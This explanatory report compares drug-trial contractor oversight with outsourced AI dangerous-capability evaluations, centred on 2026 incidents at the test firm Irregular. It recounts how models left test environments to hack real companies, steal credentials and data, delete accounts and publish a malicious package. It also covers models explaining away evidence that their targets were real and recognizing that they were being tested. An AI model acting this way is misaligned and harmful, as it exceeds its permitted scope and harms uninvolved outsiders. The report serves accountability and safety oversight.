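# Accountability when AI labs outsource dangerous capability evaluations: what drug-trial oversight offers

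## What is outsourced, and how drug trials are outsourced

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models, run these tests before releasing a model, and they often pay outside firms to build or operate them. If a test does damage while a contractor is running it, it is unclear whether the lab or the contractor should be accountable. This question arose in practice in 2026, when a misconfigured test environment at the firm Irregular let models from several labs reach the internet and break into real organizations' systems.

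Drug companies have similarly outsourced much of their testing of new drugs on people for decades. They use contract research organizations (CROs), under rules on who stays responsible, what the parties must document and who may check the work. Those rules are an obvious source of ideas for AI evaluations, provided one accounts for how the two kinds of testing differ.

### What an evaluation looks like

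A common test of hacking skills is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human security specialists also use for practice. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI lab Anthropic, describes the format. The model receives a fictional scenario and is told that secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. The machines and the network make up the test environment, which should have no connection to real systems. A run is one attempt by a model, and the transcript is the record of the model's reasoning and actions in that run. The scope of a test is the set of systems and actions it permits.

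Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges. Newer tests are more elaborate. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one that measures whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get sensitive data from a production database. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, learn how the target is laid out, extract the data and try to avoid detection. A run can last hundreds of turns. A model is agentic when it uses tools to take many actions in a row without a person approving each one.

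The score from such a test depends partly on the harness and the budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) stresses the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model carries out a task. OpenAI also cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still climbing at the top of the range. Whoever chooses the harness and the budget therefore influences how dangerous the model appears. When a lab outsources a test, the contractor may make some of those choices.

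Labs run these tests before release to help decide what safeguards the released model needs. During testing, they switch off some of the safeguards used in ordinary operation, such as classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) and other monitoring, because these would block the behavior being tested. A low score may also reflect a model's refusal to do the task rather than a lack of skill, and OpenAI wants evaluators to report how many results were spoiled by refusals. In the evaluations that went wrong in 2026, Anthropic's models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. For some other tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

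The test itself is therefore hazardous. Nobody yet knows what the model can do, some of its safeguards are off, and it has been instructed to attack something. Safety then depends mostly on isolating the test environment, but making the test realistic can weaken that isolation. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organization Apollo Research, says that a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal testing, so public release is no longer the threshold that matters.

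### Why labs hire outsiders

Anthropic says it uses external partners because they offer more diverse environments and scenarios than it could build alone, and an independent view of its models.

Specialist knowledge is part of the first reason, and it can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. According to Canal, one leading AI company dismissed the concern and told him its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead. This is one contractor's account, but it shows how a client's preferences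 can make a test riskier.

Building tests and judging models are different services, even when one firm sells both. An evaluation contractor builds or operates a test environment for a lab, and can do that well without publishing any findings. An independent assessor judges a lab's models or practices and reports on them. OpenAI makes a related distinction in its glossary between an evaluation, which is a particular test, and an assessment, which is a broader judgment that may also rest on documents and interviews. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, acts as an assessor when it reviews a lab's conduct. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic began discussing such a review with METR, including access to all the transcripts.

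The work is mostly automatic. Irregular reports that testing before a release typically takes at least thousands of simulations. These cover the model awaiting release and at least one baseline model, and their settings vary between experiments to represent different threats. Results are typically due in about 48 to 72 hours. When Anthropic reviewed its hacking evaluations in July 2026, there were 141,006 runs. Reading the transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person working full time more than eleven years.

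Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and usage caps on that connection keep them from running large tests in the time they have.

### How a drug trial divides the work

A drug trial divides the corresponding tasks among more parties, and the rules define each party. US drug regulations, in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, define the sponsor as the person or organization that takes responsibility for a clinical investigation and initiates it. The sponsor is usually the company developing the drug and does not normally treat participants. Participants receive the drug under the immediate direction of the investigator, typically a physician, at a hospital or clinic called the trial site.

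A CRO is an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations. It may design the protocol (the trial's written plan), monitor the trial or prepare documents for the regulator. *Unlocking the potential of Contract Research Organizations in Africa's clinical trials ecosystem* also lists choosing sites, helping to recruit participants, managing data and doing the statistics. Few CROs do all of this on one trial, so a sponsor may have several contractors at once. The sponsor can transfer legal duties to a CRO along with the tasks, but only in writing.

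Two outside bodies can stop a trial before the first dose. An ethics committee of medical professionals and lay members, called an institutional review board in the US, reviews the protocol, the suitability of the investigator and facilities, and how participants will give consent. The sponsor must also file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees, unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. A clinical hold is an order that delays a planned trial or suspends a running one, for example because participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk or because the investigators lack the right qualifications.

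The number of people exposed to the drug then grows with each phase. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, and researchers mainly study how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 usually involves no more than several hundred patients, and researchers look for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand participants and provides the evidence on overall benefit and risk.

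Good Clinical Practice (GCP) is the international standard for running clinical trials, set out in guideline E6 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The ICH first adopted the guideline in 1996 and completed its third revision, E6(R3), in January 2025. The FDA (2025) issued the revision as final guidance that September, and the European Medicines Agency published the current consolidated text as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). GCP is meant to protect participants and make results reliable, and a shared standard also lets regulators in one country accept data from another. GCP distinguishes audits, which are examinations by the sponsor, a contractor or the institution where the trial takes place, from inspections, which are official reviews by a regulator. Inspectors may visit the CRO's premises as well as the sponsor's.

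Outsourcing under these rules is now normal. *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, includes estimates by Ken Getz of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. He puts CRO and technology vendor services at $95.6 billion of the $181.9 billion in development spending for 2025, or about 53%. In 2000 the share was about 19%. Both shares include technology vendors, so the share for CROs alone is lower. The trade association ACRO reports that seven of its member companies worked on 7,634 studies in 2025, with 1.4 million patients and volunteers.

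Drug trials take much longer than AI testing. In Getz's data, mid- and late-stage trials outside cancer and rare diseases took an average of 1,081 days from final protocol to closed database. With about three years to work with, a sponsor can spend weeks examining a CRO before the trial begins. An AI lab that wants results in three days has time for such an examination only if it does it well before any particular model is ready.

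### How the roles correspond

| Drug trial | AI evaluation | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | AI lab | Close. Each develops the product, starts the testing and picks the contractor. |
| Investigational drug | Unreleased model | Partial. Both have unknown effects, but the model takes actions of its own. |
| CRO | Evaluation contractor | Close for hired work. The contractor may also own the test environment. |
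| Investigator | Staff who launch and watch the runs | Loose. Lab and contractor may share the job. |
| Trial site | Test environment | Partial. Both are where the hazardous work happens, but a site does not have to be sealed. |
| Protocol | Test design, including scope | Close in purpose. |
| Participant | None inside the test | Poor. Those at risk are outsiders. |
| Ethics committee | No standard equivalent | None. |
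| FDA inspector | Independent assessor | Weak. The inspector has legal powers, while the assessor usually needs the lab's permission. |

Any argument for borrowing from drug-trial oversight depends mostly on the rows for sponsor and CRO. A lab, like a sponsor, knows its product best, decides that the test will happen and gains from the result. The contractor, like a CRO, knows the test environment better than its client. Each side can therefore assume that the other has dealt with a risk, and much of the paperwork in drug trials exists to prevent that assumption.

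The row for the inspector needs more caution. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." An FDA inspector does not depend on the sponsor's goodwill for access. Calling an assessor an inspector would imply that the AI field has a check it mostly lacks.

### Three differences between the fields

Consent is the clearest difference between drug trials and capability evaluations. Under GCP, a trial participant has the trial explained to her, can ask questions, and signs and dates a consent form before taking part. If she falls ill, she has an investigator to call. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the targets are supposed to be fictional. If containment fails, the exercise harms outsiders who never agreed to take part and may not notice the harm. When Anthropic contacted the organizations its models had broken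 into, neither of the first two it reached had detected the intrusion. Consent forms don't help here because nobody can identify in advance everyone who might be harmed. The most useful drug-trial rules are those that contain hazards and those that require someone to look for harm and report it.

Unlike a drug, which someone administers at a dose fixed by the protocol, a model also acts by itself and may take steps that the people who wrote the test did not foresee. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That could happen even if a contractor followed its written plan exactly, so checking the paperwork has to be combined with technical limits on what the model can reach and with someone watching the run.

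A model may also recognize a test and behave differently because of it, which affects the results. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release or cause developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an evaluation in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Drug researchers conceal who got the real drug because participants and doctors may change their behavior if they know, but the drug itself can't recognize that it is being tested.

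Finally, no US federal agency can refuse an AI lab a license because its evaluations were poorly done. A drug sponsor needs the FDA's assent to begin a trial and its approval to sell the drug. In the later phases, the agency also reviews whether a trial is likely to produce data good enough for that approval. Careless work by a CRO can therefore keep the sponsor's drug off the market. A lab still has its own reasons to want sound results, since it relies on them to choose safeguards.

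State laws have begun to fill part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. Congress still had only proposals in the fall of 2026. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but they had published no text by mid-September. Senator Maria Cantwell followed in October with a separate set of principles, covered in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell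 looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). As reported, the Senate draft's blocking power applies to a model's release, whereas a clinical hold can stop a drug trial itself.

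## The 2026 test failures at Irregular

Between January and July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests that Irregular had built. The models should have attacked only fictional companies, but the test network had a working internet connection, and in a small share of runs they used it to reach outside targets. Nobody noticed for months, until Anthropic found the first cases in late July. It looked only because of an unrelated accident at OpenAI.

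### The break-ins

The earliest known case dates from January and involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognized that the exercise had become impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. It then explored its surroundings, found a way onto the internet and got into an unrelated third party's machine. There it collected credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to access, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model had used up its token budget.

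Anthropic's other three incidents happened from April onward. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 ended up at the same real company in four runs of an exercise that asked it to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked it instead. It downloaded all the users' email addresses and chat histories, deleted an account, and continued until the company's system stopped responding. This account is more serious than the one Anthropic gave in July, which mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows.

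Claude Mythos 5 did its harm less directly, by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. It expected the fictional company to install the package. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to examine them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. The model spent most of the run getting the package published. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account, a step Anthropic considers unlikely to be part of any capture-the-flag exercise.

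The last of the three failures involved an internal research model. The test environment automatically switched off the target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working. With its target gone, the model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines, broke into one company's application, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the system remotely. Later it recognized the name of a real company, classified the system as out of scope and stopped.

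Google's cases date from May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model was looking for information held by a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others, it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems. It stopped once it determined that the companies were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly took no information. Google told reporters that the companies suffered no damage (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

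Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported the breach, citing unnamed sources who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed a company's internal systems. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Meta later said the breach occurred in early July and acknowledged that the model had accessed information and changed a website's database.

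OpenAI (2026) described one incident in which the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model exploited a basic vulnerability in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. By early August, Irregular had identified no effects beyond that site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

Irregular acknowledges that different models targeted the matching domain and that the incident involved several of its clients, so models from more than one lab seem to have broken into the same poorly secured organization. While inside its systems, Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind.

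### How the cases came to light

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, an escape from a test the lab was running without a contractor. In the Irregular tests, by contrast, the route out of the test environment was already open.

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23 and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It informed Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. Irregular informed OpenAI on July 29 and later told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. OpenAI published its statement on August 4, and Meta confirmed its case on August 5. Google confirmed its case on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it.

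Irregular was less forthcoming while this was going on. On August 7, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that a spokesperson, asked whether any other clients were affected, had said the investigation was ongoing and the company could not go into details. If Irregular had told every relevant lab by the end of July, it already knew about Google when the spokesperson replied. In its written account that month, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers. But Google did not comment publicly until mid-September, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

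Anthropic's count also grew, to four incidents in seven runs. Its July review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a batch of runs that had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and discovered the January incident in it. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity.

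In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler explanation than any of the written statements. He told a Bloomberg conference in London that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected this the same day. He also cited time pressure. EconoTimes, which relays his remarks from Bloomberg, adds that Irregular was still preparing a white paper on safe evaluation practices and had not announced a publication date.

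### Where the accounts differ

The companies agree on the basic facts, but Irregular and its clients describe several important points differently.

| Question | Irregular's account | The labs' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How many scenarios were involved? | One, in which a fictional name matched a real domain | Anthropic: a different scenario in each incident |
| What did the instructions cover? | The target's name and its internal addresses | Anthropic: no prompt stated which systems were in scope |
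| Why was the internet reachable? | Someone made access available unintentionally | Anthropic: a misunderstanding between lab and contractor. OpenAI: a misconfiguration |
| What do the incidents reveal about the models? | Nothing notable about any specific model | Anthropic: misaligned behavior. Google, via Xinhua: no misalignment |

Irregular's description of a single scenario fits the attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model, but not the malicious package on PyPI or the research model whose target had shut down. Irregular did say that it would focus mainly on one incident, so it may have been describing the part of the problem that its clients had in common. But it also wrote in its summary that the issue originated from a single scenario, which is too narrow for Anthropic's cases. The distinction matters because a better fictional name would have protected the company that Opus 4.7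 attacked, but would not have prevented Anthropic's other three incidents, which required only the open connection.

The accounts of Google's cases also do not quite match. Irregular mentions one instance in which a model strayed to a second site with a somewhat similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials. According to Xinhua, the *Journal* reported that Gemini used exposed credentials in two runs.

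Irregular stresses that nobody instructed the models to attack the real domain, while Anthropic concedes that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the scope. Both statements can be true, because an internal address identifies where a model's target should be but doesn't rule out looking elsewhere. Anthropic also calls the text "our evaluation prompt", so at least part of the omission was Anthropic's.

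The open connection is harder to explain. In July, Anthropic described it as both a wrong setting, which would be one party's mistake, and a misunderstanding, which would mean the two parties never settled what the setting should be. Lahav's remarks suggest a mistake. But Sabin reported in Axios that, according to a source familiar with the matter, the labs and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, which left ambiguities about how to run evaluations that typically have internet access. If that is right, an engineer at Irregular could have seen a live connection and assumed it was intended, while Anthropic was writing prompts that assured its models there was none. The public record doesn't settle which version is correct.

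### How each company assigned blame

Meta blamed Irregular most directly. Its spokesperson attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But in a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's own containment, its ability to detect anomalies as they happen, and how it authorizes tests with reduced safeguards.

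Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with its partner to change the partner's testing processes. OpenAI also traced the fault to the contractor's test environment, but promised to review its own approach to outside testing. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, agrees on scope, decides on requests for internet access, and sets expectations for monitoring and when to stop a test.

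Anthropic went furthest, acknowledging missed safeguards on both sides and saying it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a commitment about repairs, not an admission of legal fault. It resembles what engineers call a blameless postmortem, which aims to correct a system without looking for a culprit. This approach has a practical advantage over Meta's position, because a lab that takes it will examine its own prompts, harness and monitoring even when someone else made the first error.

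### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the model itself is disposed to behave. It argued that Claude had been misled, because Anthropic had told it there was no internet access, and in its reasoning Claude mostly treated the systems it met as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

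Anthropic had changed its view because of experiments. In one, researchers took the outputs that Claude Mythos 5 received during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, without the history of the task. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% that way. The model could recognize the evidence, but during the task it explained it away. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

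The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, as before. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic calls this willingness to keep going despite possible harm "recklessness".

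Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In unmodified replays, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23%, and a more forceful note in the user's turn brought it to zero. The model would probably have respected a limit on access if it had been given one.

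The findings on the internal research model weaken the most encouraging part of the July account. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic then because its newest model had stopped by itself. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It might still have stopped eventually, since even a small chance adds up over a long run, but Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

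These experiments are limited because the replays use edited transcripts, AI graders classified most of the outputs, and only a handful of incidents exist to study. Anthropic also looked inside the models for signs that their stated beliefs differed from their internal states, but it considers those results only weakly suggestive. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, and those comparisons are enough to reject the idea that the models were simply fooled.

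Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training, but it did identify a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practiced on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded behavior was to accept failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks was an error and that this probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behavior.

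A popular reading treats the incidents as a problem of supplier management rather than model capability. Constantin (2026) argues for it in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, on the grounds that the cause was one misconfigured environment, not four labs losing control of four models. The argument has considerable merit, since the same supplier was involved every time and Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

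But the open connection only made it possible for a model to reach outsiders. By Irregular's account, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. In most of Anthropic's cases, the trouble started when the model was stuck because its target was broken, switched off or too hard to crack. What the model did next depended on its training, on the prompt and, in January, on a command for giving up. Anthropic was responsible for the training and the command, and at least partly for the prompt. A lab that treated the incidents purely as a supplier problem would audit or replace the contractor and leave its own model unchanged. Google's position deserves some caution for the same reason. It is reassuring that Gemini stopped in all its reported cases, but the research model at Anthropic also stopped, and it rarely did so again when researchers replayed the moment.

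### Where the failure could have been stopped

Irregular and the labs had at least eight chances to prevent the break-ins or cut them short, listed here roughly in the order they arose.

1. Irregular could have caught the matching name. It normally checks that a fictional company doesn't overlap with a real one, but its initial review missed this domain. People register new domains all the time, so Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run.
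2. Lab and contractor could have agreed in writing whether the test should have internet access and who would make sure of it. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each challenge's setup and assumptions with its clients.
3. Either side could have tested every path to the internet before the first run. Lahav's claim of a same-day fix suggests that the fault was not a difficult one. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.
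4. The prompt could have been accurate and could have listed the permitted targets. This would have helped, but not reliably. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, and an OpenAI model still took two unsanctioned actions involving outside services. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.
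5. The run could have ended when the target failed. In January the model asked to stop and couldn't. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a penalty-free way to quit, the model took it every time within four turns of losing its target.
6. Someone could have watched the runs as they happened. They lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time to step in. The AI Security Institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after its own test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so existing tools tend to flag legitimate moves as well.
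7. Anthropic or Irregular could have read the January transcript soon after the run. The model had escaped by the same path that the research model later used, and closing it then could have prevented at least that later break-in.
8. Anthropic could have tested for this behavior before relying on the models to stay within bounds. It had never tried its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has now added one to its tests before release.

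## Deciding which duties the contractor takes on

Several of the missed chances at Irregular, such as testing the network before the first run, had no clear owner. Drug regulators address this problem by specifying in advance who is responsible for a task that the sponsor delegates. US drug law lets a contractor take on both a duty and the responsibility for it, but under US device law, EU law and the international GCP standard, the sponsor remains responsible whatever the contract says.

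Answering for a task here means being accountable to the regulator if it goes wrong. Contracts and courts mostly settle the separate question of who compensates the people harmed.

### The US drug rule

Under section 312.52 of the federal drug regulations (eCFR), a sponsor may transfer responsibility for any or all of its obligations to a contract research organization. The general obligations are to choose qualified investigators, give them the information they need, ensure that the trial is properly monitored and follows its protocol, and promptly tell the FDA and the investigators about significant new risks. The transfer must be in writing. A sponsor that transfers only some obligations must describe each one, and it keeps any it doesn't describe.

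Because of that default, someone is always responsible for each duty. A sponsor that wants to pass a duty on has to name it, so the CRO can see what it is accepting. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011), Ann Meeker O'Connell, then an acting associate director at the FDA, said that sponsors still run into problems when the transfer of duties is unclear. They can also run into problems when they do little to oversee the ongoing work.

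A CRO that accepts an obligation must follow the regulations governing that obligation, and it faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it fails. For any duty the CRO has accepted, the word "sponsor" in the regulations also means the CRO. The FDA applied this rule in a 2015 warning letter to a CRO, from which CenterWatch published excerpts. The agency cited the CRO under the sections on sponsors' duties because its monitoring had missed that investigators were reporting serious adverse events late.

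Under FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the sponsor's application must also name the CRO, identify the study and list the obligations transferred. Because the FDA already holds this list, the sponsor and the CRO can't easily rewrite it if they get into a dispute after an accident.

However, the rule lets a sponsor that transfers all its duties say so in one general sentence instead of listing them. Such a transfer is complete on paper, but neither company has had to think through the individual duties.

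The wording also leaves unclear whether a transfer releases the sponsor. Taken literally, it means that a company that has transferred its responsibility no longer has it. Lawyers in the field advise against relying on that reading. *Sponsors need to maintain robust oversight of CROs* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports a warning from Paula Katz, formerly of the FDA's drug compliance office, that sponsors remain ultimately responsible for what their third parties do. Elaine Tseng of the law firm King & Spalding made a similar point in FDAnews' *Sponsors' Delegation Won't Transfer Liability to CROs*. Poor oversight of CROs is also a common theme in the FDA's warning letters to sponsors, which would make little sense if a transfer ended the sponsor's responsibility.

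### Rules that keep the client responsible

The US regulations on trials of medical devices, in part 812 of the same title, contain no equivalent of section 312.52. They don't define a CRO or provide a way for a sponsor to transfer its obligations to one. A device maker can still pay a CRO to monitor a trial, but it remains responsible for ensuring proper monitoring. The rules for drugs and devices differ mainly in whether a contract can transfer the sponsor's duties. The duties themselves are much the same. In its themes from fiscal 2024 inspections, the FDA groups section 812.40, on the general responsibilities of device sponsors, with section 312.50, the counterpart for drug sponsors.

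Article 71 of EU Regulation 536/2014, the law on clinical trials of medicines, lets a sponsor delegate any or all of its tasks to a person, company or institution by written contract. The delegation does not reduce the sponsor's responsibility, in particular for the safety of participants and the reliability of the data. A US drug sponsor, by contrast, can transfer the obligations themselves.

The sponsor still has to work out how closely it must watch its contractor. According to *Contract Research Organizations* (2020), by the law firm Sidley, many drug companies outsource most of their clinical work without being clear about their own responsibilities, and inspectors are paying more attention as a result.

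ICH E6(R3), the good clinical practice guideline, combines elements of both approaches. The sponsor may transfer activities to a service provider under a documented agreement, and it keeps any that the agreement leaves out, as under the US drug rule. But the sponsor retains ultimate responsibility for the activities it transfers, and it must oversee the important ones even when the provider subcontracts them. E6(R3) is only guidance in the US, so it doesn't override section 312.52.

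| Rule | What the client can hand over | Who answers for a duty nobody wrote down | Who answers for a duty the contractor accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 21 CFR 312.52 | Responsibility for any or all obligations | Sponsor | CRO, and in practice often the sponsor too |
| US devices, 21 CFR 812 | The work only | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| EU medicines, Article 71 | Tasks, by written contract | Sponsor | Sponsor, who may have a contract claim against the CRO |
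| ICH E6(R3) | Activities, by documented agreement | Sponsor | Sponsor has ultimate responsibility, and the provider does the work |

### Two warning letters over one antibiotic

The trials of the antibiotic ceftobiprole show how the US drug rule works when something goes wrong. Johnson & Johnson developed the drug with the Swiss company Basilea for complicated skin infections, and reportedly gave the late-stage trials to ICON, a CRO based in Dublin. In June 2008 the FDA sent Johnson & Johnson a Form 483, the list of objectionable conditions that follows an inspection. The company's replies did not satisfy the agency, which sent it a warning letter on August 10, 2009 (FDA, *Warning Letters*), and sent one to ICON that November.

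PharmaTimes' *FDA warns J&J over ceftobiprole trial violations* (2009) sets out four complaints against Johnson & Johnson:

- It failed to ensure proper monitoring, and investigators kept deficient records of their patients and of the drug supply.
- It failed to ensure that the trials followed their protocols. At one site, monitors did not make sure that staff followed the procedure for concealing which treatment a patient received.
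- It failed to bring investigators into line. At one site, patients did not all start treatment on the day the protocol required.
- It failed to choose only qualified investigators. One doctor joined the trial although a report from a visit beforehand had marked him or her "not recommended", partly for poor compliance with paperwork.

The 18-page letter cited records that showed the same staff giving infusions to two patients in different places at the same time, according to Center for Health Journalism's *Drug maker bends space-time continuum!* (2009). Nine patients should have started treatment on the same day, but some waited as long as 11 days, which the FDA said put them at greater risk of sepsis and death. Staff at the trial sites made these errors, but the FDA wrote to Johnson & Johnson because a sponsor has to ensure that someone competent is checking the sites.

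ICON said much less about its own letter. ICON (2009) confirmed that the letter concerned its management of two antibiotic studies between 2004 and 2006, and that the client had received a similar one, but would not name the client. PharmaTimes' *ICON gets FDA warning over antibiotic study management* (2009) inferred from the dates and the disease that the client was Johnson & Johnson, and CenterWatch (2010) later named the company outright. The FDA faulted ICON's monitoring, according to *Ominous Clouds Over Outsourcing* (2010), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by Ken Getz of Tufts. Pharmafile's *ICON sees revenues rise in 2009* (2010) reports that the agency also objected to how the studies followed their protocol.

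So the FDA blamed both companies for inadequate monitoring. Johnson & Johnson may have kept part of that duty when it hired ICON as its CRO, in which case each company answered for its own share. Or it may have transferred the whole duty, and the FDA held it responsible anyway. The published letter doesn't show which happened, because the FDA blacked out details that would identify the other companies involved. Either way, outsourcing the work did not protect either company from blame.

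The doctor marked "not recommended" joined the trial even though someone had made the visit, reached a sensible judgment and written it down. A list of who performs each check would not have prevented that, so the agreement also has to state who must act on a bad result and who can refuse to go ahead. An AI lab would face the same problem if its contractor reported an open network route and the lab's staff, short of time, started the runs anyway.

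Johnson & Johnson faced heavier consequences than its CRO, ICON. When the FDA put off its decision on ceftobiprole in November 2008, it asked Johnson & Johnson for a new audit plan to address deficiencies in the monitoring of its CRO. At the end of 2009, the FDA recommended further clinical studies before it would consider approval (Johnson & Johnson, *FDA Issues Complete Response Letter for Ceftobiprole*, 2009). EU approval also stalled, and Johnson & Johnson's partner, Basilea, filed a claim against it for the delays. ICON received a warning letter that damaged its reputation, but it had no product of its own at risk.

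Getz and CenterWatch both describe the letter to ICON as the first time the FDA had cited a CRO for trial duties that a sponsor had delegated to it. Section 312.52 had made CROs liable for such duties since 1987, but for 22 years the FDA directed its warnings about them at sponsors. Getz gives the example of a 2007 warning letter to Aventis over misconduct in trials of the antibiotic Ketek that it had run with the CRO PPD. An AI regulator with power over contractors might also take a long time to use it.

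### Five duties in an AI evaluation

If a regulator applied these rules to AI evaluations, the lab would be the sponsor and the evaluation contractor would be the CRO. The most important duties would be containing the model, defining the scope, monitoring the runs, stopping them when necessary, and notifying people afterward. The lab would have ultimate responsibility for all five under the device rule, Article 71, and E6(R3), and the contract would only settle who does the work. Under the US drug rule, the contract could also transfer the responsibility to the contractor.

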